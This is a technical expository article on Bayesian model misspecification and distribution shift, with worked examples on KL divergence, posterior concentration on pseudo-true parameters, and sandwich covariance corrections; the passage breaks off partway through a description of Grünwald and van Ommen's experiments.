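# Bayesian model misspecification as an explanation for failures outside the training distribution

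## Models, Bayesian updating and changes in the data

Bayesian model misspecification occurs when someone applies Bayes' rule, which revises probabilities in light of data, to a set of candidate models, none of which matches the process that produced the data. Statisticians consider this normal in applied work, because almost every workable model simplifies. Machine learning researchers also use it to explain why a system can predict accurately on data that resemble its training data but fail on other kinds of data.

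The data-generating process is the real process, usually unknown, that produces inputs x and outputs y, such as the processes in the body that link a CT scan to a later diagnosis. A learner is any procedure that fits a model to data, from least squares to the training of a large neural network. Its model class is the set of probability distributions it can represent by varying its parameters. A model class is well-specified if it contains the data-generating process and misspecified otherwise.

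### Bayesian updating on a straight line

A parametric model, p(y | x, θ), gives a probability distribution over the output y for each input x and each setting θ of the parameters. For a straight line with Gaussian noise, θ consists of an intercept a and a slope b, and the model is

y = a + bx + noise,

where the noise follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(θ), which is a probability distribution over the parameters before any data arrive. Given a dataset D, each setting of the parameters also has a likelihood, p(D | θ), the probability of the observed outputs if that setting were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

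p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator is the same for every θ and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that five measurements at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give y = −2.5, −1.5, 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the coefficients a and b have independent Gaussian priors centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. The line y = 1 + 2x is within half a unit of every measurement, and its squared errors add up to 1. The line y = x is off by as much as 2.5 units, and its squared errors add up to 13. Under Gaussian noise the likelihood is proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of squared errors, so the likelihood of y = 1 + 2x is e⁶, or about 400, times that of y = x. The prior density of y = x is about 1.65 times that of y = 1 + 2x, because its coefficients are closer to zero. Combining the likelihood and the prior gives y = 1 + 2x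 about 245 times the posterior density of y = x.

Bayes' rule makes this comparison for all lines at once. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior is also Gaussian. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2025) derives exact formulas for its centre and width. Here they give a slope of 1.80 with a standard deviation of 0.31, and an intercept of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Least squares on the same points gives 1.85 and 1.00, so the prior has moved both estimates slightly towards zero.

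Usually the aim is to predict a new output y′ at a new input x′. The posterior predictive does this by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

For the straight line, this integral also has an exact solution. The predictive variance is the noise variance plus the variance of the line's height at x′. At x′ = 0, in the middle of the measurements, the prediction is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 1.09, nearly all of it from noise. At x′ = 10, the prediction is 19.0 with a standard deviation of 3.3, because any error in the slope is multiplied by ten there.

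A Bayesian prediction therefore does become less certain away from the data, but the extra uncertainty only concerns which line is the right one. If someone took a hundred readings at each of the five inputs, the standard deviation of the line at x′ = 10 would fall from about 3.2 to 0.3. This standard deviation depends on the inputs, the noise level and the width of the prior, but not on the measured outputs, so it would be the same if the real relation bent sharply at x = 3. Ting notes that the posterior closes in on the true intercept and slope as observations accumulate, provided that a straight line is the right description.

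### KL divergence and maximum likelihood

To speak of a "best" model when none is right, one needs a measure of how wrong a model is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. For a true distribution q and a model p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)] dy,

with a sum in place of the integral when y takes separate values, as in the toss of a coin.

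An ideal code built from a model uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome to which the model gives probability p, so more probable outcomes get shorter codes. The KL divergence, with logarithms to base 2, is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed when the code is built from the wrong model instead of the true distribution. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 90%, the divergence is 0.74 bits per toss. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model gives heads a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. As *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out, the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, but it is not strictly a distance because it is not symmetric. The divergence is largest when the model gives very little probability to things that happen often.

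Maximum likelihood is the practice of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. On a large dataset it comes to nearly the same thing as minimising KL divergence, for reasons that *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) sets out in a few lines. The logarithm of the ratio splits the divergence into two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(y) log q(y) dy − ∫ q(y) log p(y | θ) dy.

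The integral of q log q depends only on the real process, so minimising the divergence over θ means maximising the other integral, which is the average log-likelihood over everything the process might produce. Nobody can compute that average, since q is unknown, but the training data are a sample from q, so the average log-likelihood over N training examples approaches it as N grows. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) observes that both linear regression and neural network training fit this description.

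When the model predicts y from x, the average also runs over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data. If the model is the straight line a + bx with Gaussian noise, and the real relation is some function f(x) with the same noise, the KL divergence at a single input x is (f(x) − a − bx)² / 2σ², where σ² is the noise variance. This is proportional to the squared gap between the truth and the line. With a lot of data, maximum likelihood therefore picks the line with the smallest average squared gap, and inputs that are common in the training data count for more in that average than rare ones.

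### The MAP estimate and ordinary network training

A neural network is also a parametric model. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) treats it as a distribution over outputs given an input and a set of weights, w. Common loss functions are then negative log-likelihoods. Squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise around the network's output, and cross-entropy corresponds to a classifier that outputs a probability for each class. Training a network to minimise such a loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation.

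Most training adds a further ingredient, weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. *Gaussian Neural Networks (2026)* describes it as a strong default. It has a Bayesian reading through the MAP estimate (short for maximum a posteriori), the single parameter setting with the highest posterior density. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum:

log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) + constant.

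With Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a Gaussian prior of variance η² centred on zero, maximising this sum is the same as minimising

(sum of squared errors) + λ (sum of squared weights), with λ = σ²/η².

The second term is weight decay. A stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior around zero or noisier data. In the five-measurement example, λ is 0.25, and minimising the penalised error gives the same slope, 1.80, and intercept, 0.95, as before, because the peak of a Gaussian is also its mean.

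For a real network, the resemblance is looser. Engineers usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data, without asking what prior they believe in. The posterior over millions of weights is not a Gaussian with one peak, and the optimiser stops at a low point of the loss that may not be the lowest. The larger difference from full Bayesian inference is that a MAP estimate discards the rest of the posterior. At x′ = 10, the MAP line and the posterior predictive both predict 19.0, but the MAP prediction has a standard deviation of only 1, which accounts for the noise but not for uncertainty about the slope.

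The prior matters less as data accumulate, because the log-likelihood adds a term for every example while the log prior stays the same size. In the straight-line case, the MAP estimate, the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate all converge to the same value, whether or not the data come from a line.

### Data outside the training distribution

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they don't. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers apply "out-of-distribution" only to classes that were absent from training, while others include changes of style or context within familiar classes. The misspecification explanation relies on the broader usage. The term also doesn't specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*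 (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by trial and error, where the starting conditions, the observations or the rewards might each differ.

An out-of-distribution input can be ordinary, because training sets can have gaps. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collection of cat and dog pictures from which some breeds are missing.

Standard tests of a model do not reveal problems of this kind. Researchers usually split one sample at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts come from the same population. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe a 2017 competition in which entrants predicted from a CT scan whether a person would receive a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. The people in the dataset had to be smokers and could not have had recent medical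 problems such as pneumonia. A hospital sees a much wider range of patients, and a winning classifier might mistake the signs of some other disease for cancer. Its score on held-out scans from the competition would not reveal such errors, and collecting more scans under the same rules would not help.

A joint distribution over inputs and outputs factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), and a shift can change either factor. In a covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace this definition to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work of 2000. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example: a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs has to sort cartoons, which look quite different but still show cats and dogs.

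The other possibility is a change in p(y | x), which many authors call concept shift. The same textbook's example is the names of soft drinks in the United States. A can called "soda" in one region is called "pop" in another, so data from the first region are misleading about the second. A system that has learned the local word gives the wrong answer after a move, even though the cans look the same.

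Covariate shift and concept shift can be hard to tell apart in practice. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the new inputs lie where the training distribution put no probability. The training distribution fixes p(y | x) only where inputs can occur, so at any other input there is no old relation to compare with the new one. For example, a training set of photographs doesn't determine how cartoons should be labeled. People count a change from photographs to cartoons as covariate shift because they know from other sources that the words "cat" and "dog" apply to both. Chen and Xia's own definition compares the outputs at pairs of training and test inputs, most of them close to each other.

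Misspecification matters most as an explanation for failures under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outputs does not. If that relation changes, even a model that captured the old one perfectly will fail, so misspecification is not needed to explain the failure. Under covariate shift, a well-specified model class can still lead to the right predictor, provided that the data are plentiful and the training inputs cover the new ones well enough. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this result as well known, but calls the understanding of how covariate shift interacts with a misspecified class "fairly immature".

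According to the misspecification explanation, no setting of the model's parameters can represent the data-generating process. Training finds the setting that best approximates the process on the training inputs, but this approximation is poor on inputs from outside the training distribution.

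## What it means for a model to be misspecified

Suppose that data come from a distribution with density g, and that a model gives them the density p(·; θ) when its parameters have the setting θ. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls the model correctly specified if some setting θ* makes p(·; θ*) the distribution that the data really follow. It is misspecified if

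g ≠ p(·; θ) for every allowed θ.

The definition relates a model class to a source of data, so the same class can be well-specified for one problem and misspecified for another, as *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) notes. The definition doesn't determine whether the model or the data is at fault. Jewson gives the example of outliers, which a statistician may treat as bad data or as a sign that the model lacks a component.

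### What can be wrong

The straight-line model with independent Gaussian noise combines several assumptions, and any one of them can be false while the others hold. The regression function, which gives the average of y at each x, may not be a line. For example, if the real relation is y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the line with the smallest average squared error is the flat line y = 1/3. This line is off by 2/3 at both ends of the range, and more measurements will not remove that error.

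A model may also assume the wrong shape for the noise. Kato, Tax and Loog (2023), in *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification*, consider noise with heavy tails, meaning that large deviations are fairly common. A model that assumes Gaussian noise cannot match the true distribution in this case, even with infinite data. They also describe a driving model at a fork in the road. If the model assumes Gaussian outputs, it predicts the mean of the two correct directions and sends the car between the lanes.

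A model that omits a relevant variable can be correctly specified for the training distribution and still fail outside it. Suppose a crop's yield is y = x + 2z plus noise, where x is rainfall and z is fertiliser, and the model uses only rainfall. If farmers in the training region spread more fertiliser where more rain falls, so that z equals x plus Gaussian scatter, then y equals 3x plus Gaussian noise. A line with slope 3 then describes yield given rainfall exactly, so the model is not misspecified. It fails in a region where farmers ignore the rain, because the slope there is 1. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) reject the idea of omitted-variable bias for observational data of this kind. They argue that regressions with more or fewer inputs each have their own slopes, and that none of these regressions is the true one.

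Most models treat the examples as independent, and they are misspecified when the examples are not. Suppose someone takes ten readings of a quantity on each of ten days. Each reading has its own Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, and all the readings from one day share a second, independent Gaussian error with the same standard deviation. A model with independent Gaussian noise of variance 2 describes any single reading correctly. But it gives the overall average a standard error of 0.14, when the correct value is 0.33, because it treats the errors in the hundred readings as independent when each day's readings share an error.

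### The M-open setting

Modellers often know from the start that their model is wrong. *Bayesian Aggregation* (Yao, 2019) summarises a 1994 classification by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith that covers this situation. In an M-closed problem, one of the candidate models is the true process, though nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the modeller has a fuller description of the process but uses simpler candidates, much as an engineer might replace a slow simulation of a bridge with a formula. In an M-open problem, the modeller knows that no candidate is true but cannot write down the truth, because it is too complicated or because they lack the time or expertise.

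A posterior probability of 95% for a model ordinarily means a 95% chance that the model is the true one. In the M-open setting, the modeller already puts that chance at zero. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, therefore states that assigning probabilities to the candidates makes no sense outside the M-closed view. These probabilities can still be computed, but Yao warns that, as data accumulate, averaging the candidates by posterior probability puts all the weight on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if others are almost as close.

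Yao instead judges models by cross-validation, which scores a model on examples left out of the fitting. The data thus stand in for the unknown process. As in other held-out tests, these examples still come from the training distribution.

*Online Prediction For Streaming Observational Data* (2025) concedes that the term "M-open" has no precise definition and that two people may reasonably disagree about whether a dataset is M-open or M-complete. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) doubts that nature generates data the way a simulator does. It uses "the data-generating process" to mean the beliefs a modeller would hold after unlimited reflection, and a working model is wrong because it only approximates those beliefs. This definition may suit a theory of rational belief, but it suits the study of failed predictions less well, since a failed prediction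 conflicts with events rather than with anyone's considered opinion.

*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013) makes the target of inference the parameter value that brings the model closest to the true distribution. If the model is correct, this is the true parameter value, so the modeller doesn't need to know whether the model is correct.

### Measuring how wrong a model is

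One measure of how close a model class is to the truth is the KL divergence from the truth to the nearest member of the class, which is zero if the class is well-specified. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* connects this divergence to an index by Bruce Lindsay and Jiawei Liu, which is roughly the number of observations needed to detect that a model is false. The chance of failing to detect this shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate equal to the KL divergence.

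Another measure is the best member's average squared error on the training inputs. For a line with Gaussian noise of known size, the two measures differ only by a constant factor.

The best line's average squared error (measured against the real relation, without noise) and its KL divergence both depend on where the training inputs lie, even if the real relation and the model class stay the same. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the real relation is y = 1 + 2x up to x = 3 and y = 7 beyond that. If the training inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the line y = 1 + 2x is exactly right and both measures are zero. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 in equal numbers, the best line is y = 3.33 + x, with an average squared error of 0.22 and a KL divergence of 0.11 (in natural logarithms).

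The worst-case pointwise error is the smallest ε for which some member of the class is within ε of the real regression function at every input. For inputs between −2 and 10, the best line by this measure is y = 1.58 + 0.83x, which is off by 2.9 units at its worst points. This error doesn't depend on the input distribution, unlike an average error, which weights the gap at each input by how often that input occurs.

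*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* uses the worst-case measure for this reason. If this measure equals ε, some member of the class has an average squared error of at most ε² under any distribution of inputs, though training may not find that member. The measure also depends on the range of inputs considered. Over all real numbers, the gap between any line and the bent relation grows without bound, so ε is infinite.

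Buja and colleagues call a fitted quantity, such as the slope of a least-squares line, well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of inputs. The slope is well-specified exactly when the true average of y at each x is linear in x, regardless of the noise. To apply the idea, they refitted a regression of homeless counts in Los Angeles census tracts, giving extra weight to different parts of an input's range. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative where that percentage was low and positive where it was high, so a single coefficient for the whole city depends on which tracts are in the sample.

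A model can be close to the truth and still give bad inferences from some datasets. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, compare two models of a quantity between 0 and 1 that are identical except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where one has almost no density for nearly all parameter values. Narrowing the gap shrinks the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same event. But after one sufficiently precise observation at 0.5, the estimated mean is 0.5 under one model and close to 1 under the other. The example needs a gap exactly where the observation falls, which looks contrived, but Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst cases in any analysis of this type depend on the data.

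### Overfitting and other problems that look similar

A learner overfits when it fits the noise in a small sample. A polynomial of degree four can pass through all five measurements from the straight-line example in the previous section, but at x = 10 it predicts about 1,850, where the line predicts 19. If the true relationship is a line, the class of polynomials of degree up to four is still well specified because it includes every line, and enough data would shrink the extra coefficients to zero. Kato and colleagues compare misspecification to bias and the error from limited data to variance. A larger class tends to reduce bias and increase variance, while more data reduce only the variance.

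A model is non-identifiable if different parameter settings produce the same distribution. In y = (a + b)x + noise, data can determine the sum a + b but not a or b individually. This does not affect predictions, because settings that the data cannot distinguish give the same predictions at every input.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data. Those predictors may disagree on other inputs. In the example above, a class with both straight and bent lines would contain the truth, but data between −2 and 2 would not be enough to identify it.

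D'Amour and colleagues also suggest how to recognise the problem. If a structural conflict between training and deployment causes a failure, two identically trained predictors should have the same defects, whereas under underspecification a new random seed can change the behaviour. As with a structural conflict, a misspecified class with a single best member should produce the same errors in every well-trained copy.

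Errors in approximate inference come from the computation. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a large network, so practitioners approximate it with a simpler distribution or with several separately trained networks. The approximation can be poor even when the model class contains the truth. Better computation would help in that case, but it would not correct a misspecified class. Kato and colleagues point out that the separately trained networks usually all belong to one class, so uncertainty estimates based on their disagreement leave out misspecification.

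### Zero and very small prior probability

A prior can exclude the truth or merely make it improbable. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, so a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the data, while one with a small positive probability can become probable quickly. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the prior gives this hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance and otherwise takes the coin to be fair. The KL divergence of the fair-coin model from the truth is 0.53 bits per toss, so each toss multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 2^0.53, or about 1.44, on average. A million is about 2²⁰, so the odds should be even after about 38 tosses.

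Suppose a model fits straight lines and has a Gaussian prior on the slope. A slope of 1,000 has a very low density under this prior, but enough data can overcome that. No amount of data can lead the model to a parabola, because the prior covers only lines and so gives parabolas probability zero. Jewson likewise argues that the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but that more data generally cannot repair a wrong model.

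With a continuous parameter, any single value has probability zero, including the true one. Statisticians therefore say that the truth is in the support of the prior if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, where neighbourhoods are defined by KL divergence. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) traces this condition to Schwartz (1965) and defines misspecification as a truth outside the support. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* also frames the problem in terms of the support.

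This version of the definition is more lenient than Jewson's. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) approximates continuous functions with regression trees, whose predictions are constant within a region and jump at its border. No tree equals a smooth curve, so the class is misspecified by Jewson's definition. But on a bounded range of inputs, trees can get arbitrarily close to the curve (neural networks have a similar property), and the prior gives positive probability to trees within any given distance of it. The posterior therefore concentrates around the true function.

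Data can overcome a small prior probability only if the competing hypotheses assign the data different probabilities. Suppose a prior gives the bent relation a one-in-a-million chance and the straight line the remaining probability. Measurements between −2 and 2 are equally likely under both, so the odds against the bent relation stay at about a million to one no matter how many are taken.

### Hard cases and the two senses of the term

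If the class contains only straight lines and all training inputs lie between −2 and 2, one member matches the truth at every training input. Whether the class is misspecified then depends on which inputs the definition covers. The class is well-specified for the training distribution but misspecified for any use that includes inputs above 3. To explain failures outside the training distribution, the definition has to cover the inputs the model receives in use. No test on the training data can then detect this kind of misspecification, however much data there is.

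In another hard case, the model has the right average but the wrong noise. The slope is then well-specified by Buja and colleagues' definition, but the wrong noise can still make Bayesian updating predict the average badly. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) gave an example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew x uniformly from −1 to 1 and set y to Gaussian noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to exactly 0. The true average of y is zero everywhere, and their candidate models, polynomials of degree up to 50 with constant noise, include that flat line. With 100 data points, the posterior still overfitted badly. It did well when they trained it without the points at (0, 0), even though those points lie exactly on the correct line. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often this happens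 with real data.

The relation between inputs and outputs may also change after training, for example through label shift, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines as a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. In a population where one person in ten is ill, it means a 50% chance. A model that correctly learned the 90% figure in the clinic would be far too confident in the wider population.

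This model is not misspecified in the narrow sense, which requires a fixed relation between inputs and outputs that lies outside the model class. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* uses the term this way, since it assumes that training and test data share one regression function.

The wide sense also covers the assumption that training and deployment share one process. Anyone who uses a posterior predictive for a new case makes this assumption, because the calculation relies on

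p(D, y′ | x′, θ) = p(D | θ) p(y′ | x′, θ),

with the same θ in both factors. If the process has changed, one setting may be right for the old data and another for the new case, but no single θ is right for both.

One objection to the wide sense is that it makes the explanation nearly empty. If every assumption holds, including the prior and the constancy of the process, no other method has a better expected log score than the posterior predictive. Any systematic failure then implies that some assumption was false, and calling the model misspecified only repeats this. Every failure would count as misspecification unless it came from bad luck or faulty computation. A change in disease prevalence and a broken sensor would both count, although they call for different remedies.

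The narrow sense is open to a milder form of the same complaint. Kato and colleagues hold that misspecification always exists, and Buja and colleagues write that there are only degrees of it. If every model is misspecified, this alone cannot explain why one fails on new inputs and another does not. The explanation must include the size and location of the mismatch, and then it makes predictions that could turn out false. In the bent-line example, the errors of y = 1 + 2x should begin at x = 3 and grow by two units per unit of x. Another thousand measurements between −2 and 2 should not change these errors, but using a class that includes bent lines, along with data from beyond the bend, should remove them.

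## What a Bayesian learner converges to when its model is wrong

Bayes' rule contains no check on whether any candidate model is true. Posterior probabilities always add up to one, so if the truth lies outside the model class, all of the probability goes to wrong models. As data accumulate, most of it usually gathers around the closest parameter, also called the pseudo-true parameter, whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the data-generating process.

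### The posterior odds of two wrong parameters

Take two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, and n independent observations from a true density g. Dividing Bayes' rule for one setting by Bayes' rule for the other removes the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

log [p(θ₁ | D) / p(θ₂ | D)] = log [p(θ₁) / p(θ₂)] + Σ log [p(yᵢ | θ₁) / p(yᵢ | θ₂)].

The prior term stays fixed while the sum grows, and by the law of large numbers the average term in the sum approaches its expected value under g. This expected value is the difference between two average log-likelihoods and therefore, as shown earlier, between two KL divergences. Writing KL(θ) for the divergence from g to the model with setting θ, for large n

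log [p(θ₁ | D) / p(θ₂ | D)] ≈ n [KL(θ₂) − KL(θ₁)].

The odds in favour of the closer setting therefore grow exponentially with n, and the argument never assumes that either setting is right.

In the earlier example of fitting a line to y = x² between −1 and 1, the best line was y = 1/3. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.044 for this line and 0.100 for the line y = 0. After 1,000 observations, the log-odds in favour of y = 1/3 are around 56, or odds of roughly 10²⁴ to one, even though both lines are wrong.

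If the class has finitely many members and one is strictly closest, this comparison is enough to show that the posterior converges to that member. With a continuous parameter, the proof must handle infinitely many alternatives at once. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. The set depends on the model, the parameters the prior allows and the actual distribution of the observations, and it may contain more than one point. Berk (1970), *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct.

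*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to very flexible classes, such as those that allow almost any smooth regression function. The two main conditions are that the prior gives enough probability to distributions nearly as close to the truth as the closest one in the class, and that the class is not too complex. Complexity matters because each distant candidate has a small chance of fitting the sample well by luck, and in a rich enough class one of them probably will. One consequence is that a learner with a flexible regression function and Gaussian noise can still find the true regression function when the real noise is not Gaussian.

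### Two equally close parameters

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two values for the probability of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, and gives them equal prior probability. Both values have a KL divergence of 0.14 from the truth, so by the formula above, the posterior odds should have no steady drift toward either one.

However, the log-odds don't stay near zero. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the log-odds follow a random walk with steps of plus or minus log 3, about 1.10. Their standard deviation after n flips is 1.10 × √n, which is 110 after 10,000 flips. Log-odds of 110 correspond to odds of nearly 10⁴⁸ to one. After 10,000 flips, the posterior has a 96% chance of giving more than 99% probability to one of the two wrong values.

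The value the learner becomes nearly certain of depends on chance and can change. A random walk of this kind keeps returning to zero, so with enough flips the learner's near-certainty switches back and forth between the two values forever. Berk's 1966 paper also gives an example in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over the closest points. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, the biologist Ziheng Yang conjectured in 2007 that this effect explains why Bayesian methods are often overconfident about evolutionary trees.

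Exact ties are unusual. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 3/4 is the closer value, and the log-odds in its favour grow by an average of 0.22 per flip, reaching about 2,200 after 10,000 flips. But the posterior needs more data to concentrate on 3/4 than it would if the model were correct. After 50 flips, there is still a 6% chance that 1/4 has the higher posterior probability, compared with about 0.004% if the true probability of heads were 3/4. Van Ommen's doctoral thesis, *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (2015), includes a similar comparison with 0.2 and 0.8 as the allowed values.

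### A posterior in a place with few data

Suppose half the data come from a Gaussian distribution with mean −3 and half from one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single Gaussian with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation fixed at 1. Its KL divergence from the truth is a constant plus half the average squared distance between the data and θ. That average is smallest when θ equals the mean of the data, so the closest parameter is θ = 0. Only about 2% of the data lie within one unit of zero, compared with 68% under the model with θ = 0.

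With a flat prior, the posterior after n observations is a Gaussian around the sample mean ȳ, with variance 1/n. After 10,000 observations, its standard deviation is 0.01. This would be the same if the data came from a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, because it depends only on n. The KL divergence from the truth to the closest model is about 3.8, and more data do not reduce it. A narrow posterior therefore means that the learner is certain which parameter is closest to the truth, but does not indicate how close that parameter is.

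How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Its estimate of the mean, zero, is correct, and no other constant has a smaller average squared error. But the model is a poor guide to which values to expect, because it puts 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96, where only 15% of the data fall.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem and the sandwich covariance

In this example, the posterior is too narrow even as an estimate of the closest parameter. The data have a variance of 10, with 1 from the spread within each group and 9 from the groups' distance to zero. The sample mean therefore has a variance of 10/n across datasets, while the posterior variance is only 1/n. The nominal 95% interval, ȳ ± 1.96/√n, contains the closest parameter in about 46% of datasets.

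The Bernstein–von Mises theorem rules this out for a correct model. It states that, under regularity conditions, the posterior for large n is approximately a Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate, and its 95% intervals contain the true parameter in about 95% of datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove a version for wrong models, where the posterior is still approximately a Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate but its 95% intervals need not have 95% coverage.

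For a single parameter, the result depends on two numbers. Let θ* be the closest parameter. The first number, V, is the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*, so that near this point

KL(θ) ≈ KL(θ*) + V (θ − θ*)² / 2.

The log posterior has a curvature of about nV at its peak, so the posterior is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/(nV). The second number, J, is the variance across observations of the derivative of log p(y | θ) at θ*. It measures how much observations differ in the direction they push the estimate. Across datasets, the maximum likelihood estimate has a variance of about J/(nV²).

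If the model is correct, J equals V and both variances are 1/(nV). Bayesian updating in effect assumes this equality, so the width of the posterior does not depend on the actual value of J. In the two-group example, V is 1 and J is 10. With several parameters, V and J become matrices and the variance of the estimate becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹.

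Kleijn and van der Vaart use the model with a fixed standard deviation of 1 to show that the coverage of a 95% interval can be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the data vary much more than the model assumes, the interval almost never contains the closest parameter, and if they vary much less, it almost always does.

One remedy is to replace the posterior with a Gaussian centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, shows that in large samples this generally lowers the expected loss from decisions about the closest parameter, averaged over repeated datasets. In the two-group example, it makes the interval 3.2 times as wide and restores 95% coverage. Letting the model estimate its own standard deviation has the same effect here, because the estimate approaches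 √10. But the fitted model is still a single broad hump around zero, where there are few data.

### When the closest parameter is not the quantity of interest

Correct coverage of the closest parameter is useful only to someone who wants to know that parameter. Econometricians have discussed this problem since at least 1982, when Halbert White warned that an estimator based on a misspecified model has a well-defined limit that may not be the quantity of interest.

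Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, examine when a Bayesian should treat the true and pseudo-true values of a parameter as the same. They define the pseudo-true value more broadly, as the minimiser of whatever measure of misfit the researcher uses, and they remove sampling error by supposing that the researcher knows the distribution of the data exactly. In one of their examples, a researcher uses logistic regression to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at two inputs that never occur in the data. Only the model links the observed inputs to the new ones. If there is no limit on how wrong the model may be, any answer at the new inputs is compatible with the data.

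A Bayesian can still reach an answer by putting a prior on how wrong the model is. Andrews and colleagues study a class of such priors and find that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only under priors that treat misspecification as negligible. Seemingly small changes to the prior break this result. To get it, the Bayesian must also keep assuming that the misspecification is as small as possible, even after the data have shown the model to be badly wrong. Anyone who uses a fitted model at new inputs without further thought is making roughly this assumption, which seems hard to defend in most applications.

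Andrews and colleagues also derive intervals for the quantity of interest that have the right average coverage under every prior in their class. The intervals centre on the pseudo-true value, and their width is proportional to the misfit that remains at the best fit. They show that the more obvious approach, which keeps every answer whose total misfit is within a fixed limit, strangely gives a narrower range of answers the worse the model fits, because the unavoidable misfit leaves less room under the limit.

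Their own intervals still use the misfit at observed inputs to gauge the error elsewhere, so the width is zero if a model fits perfectly at every observed input. In the earlier example of a relation that bends at x = 3, a straight line fits perfectly between −2 and 2, so the intervals would give no warning of the bend.

### A posterior that misses the closest parameter

The theorems above have conditions, and the posterior can behave much worse when these fail. The experiment with polynomials that the previous section described, in which half the data points sat at (0, 0), is one of a series by Grünwald and van Ommen. In their main experiments, there are 50 or 100 independent Gaussian inputs, of which only the first four matter:

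y = 0.1 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise.

The candidate models use the first p inputs and assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The prior favours small values of p.

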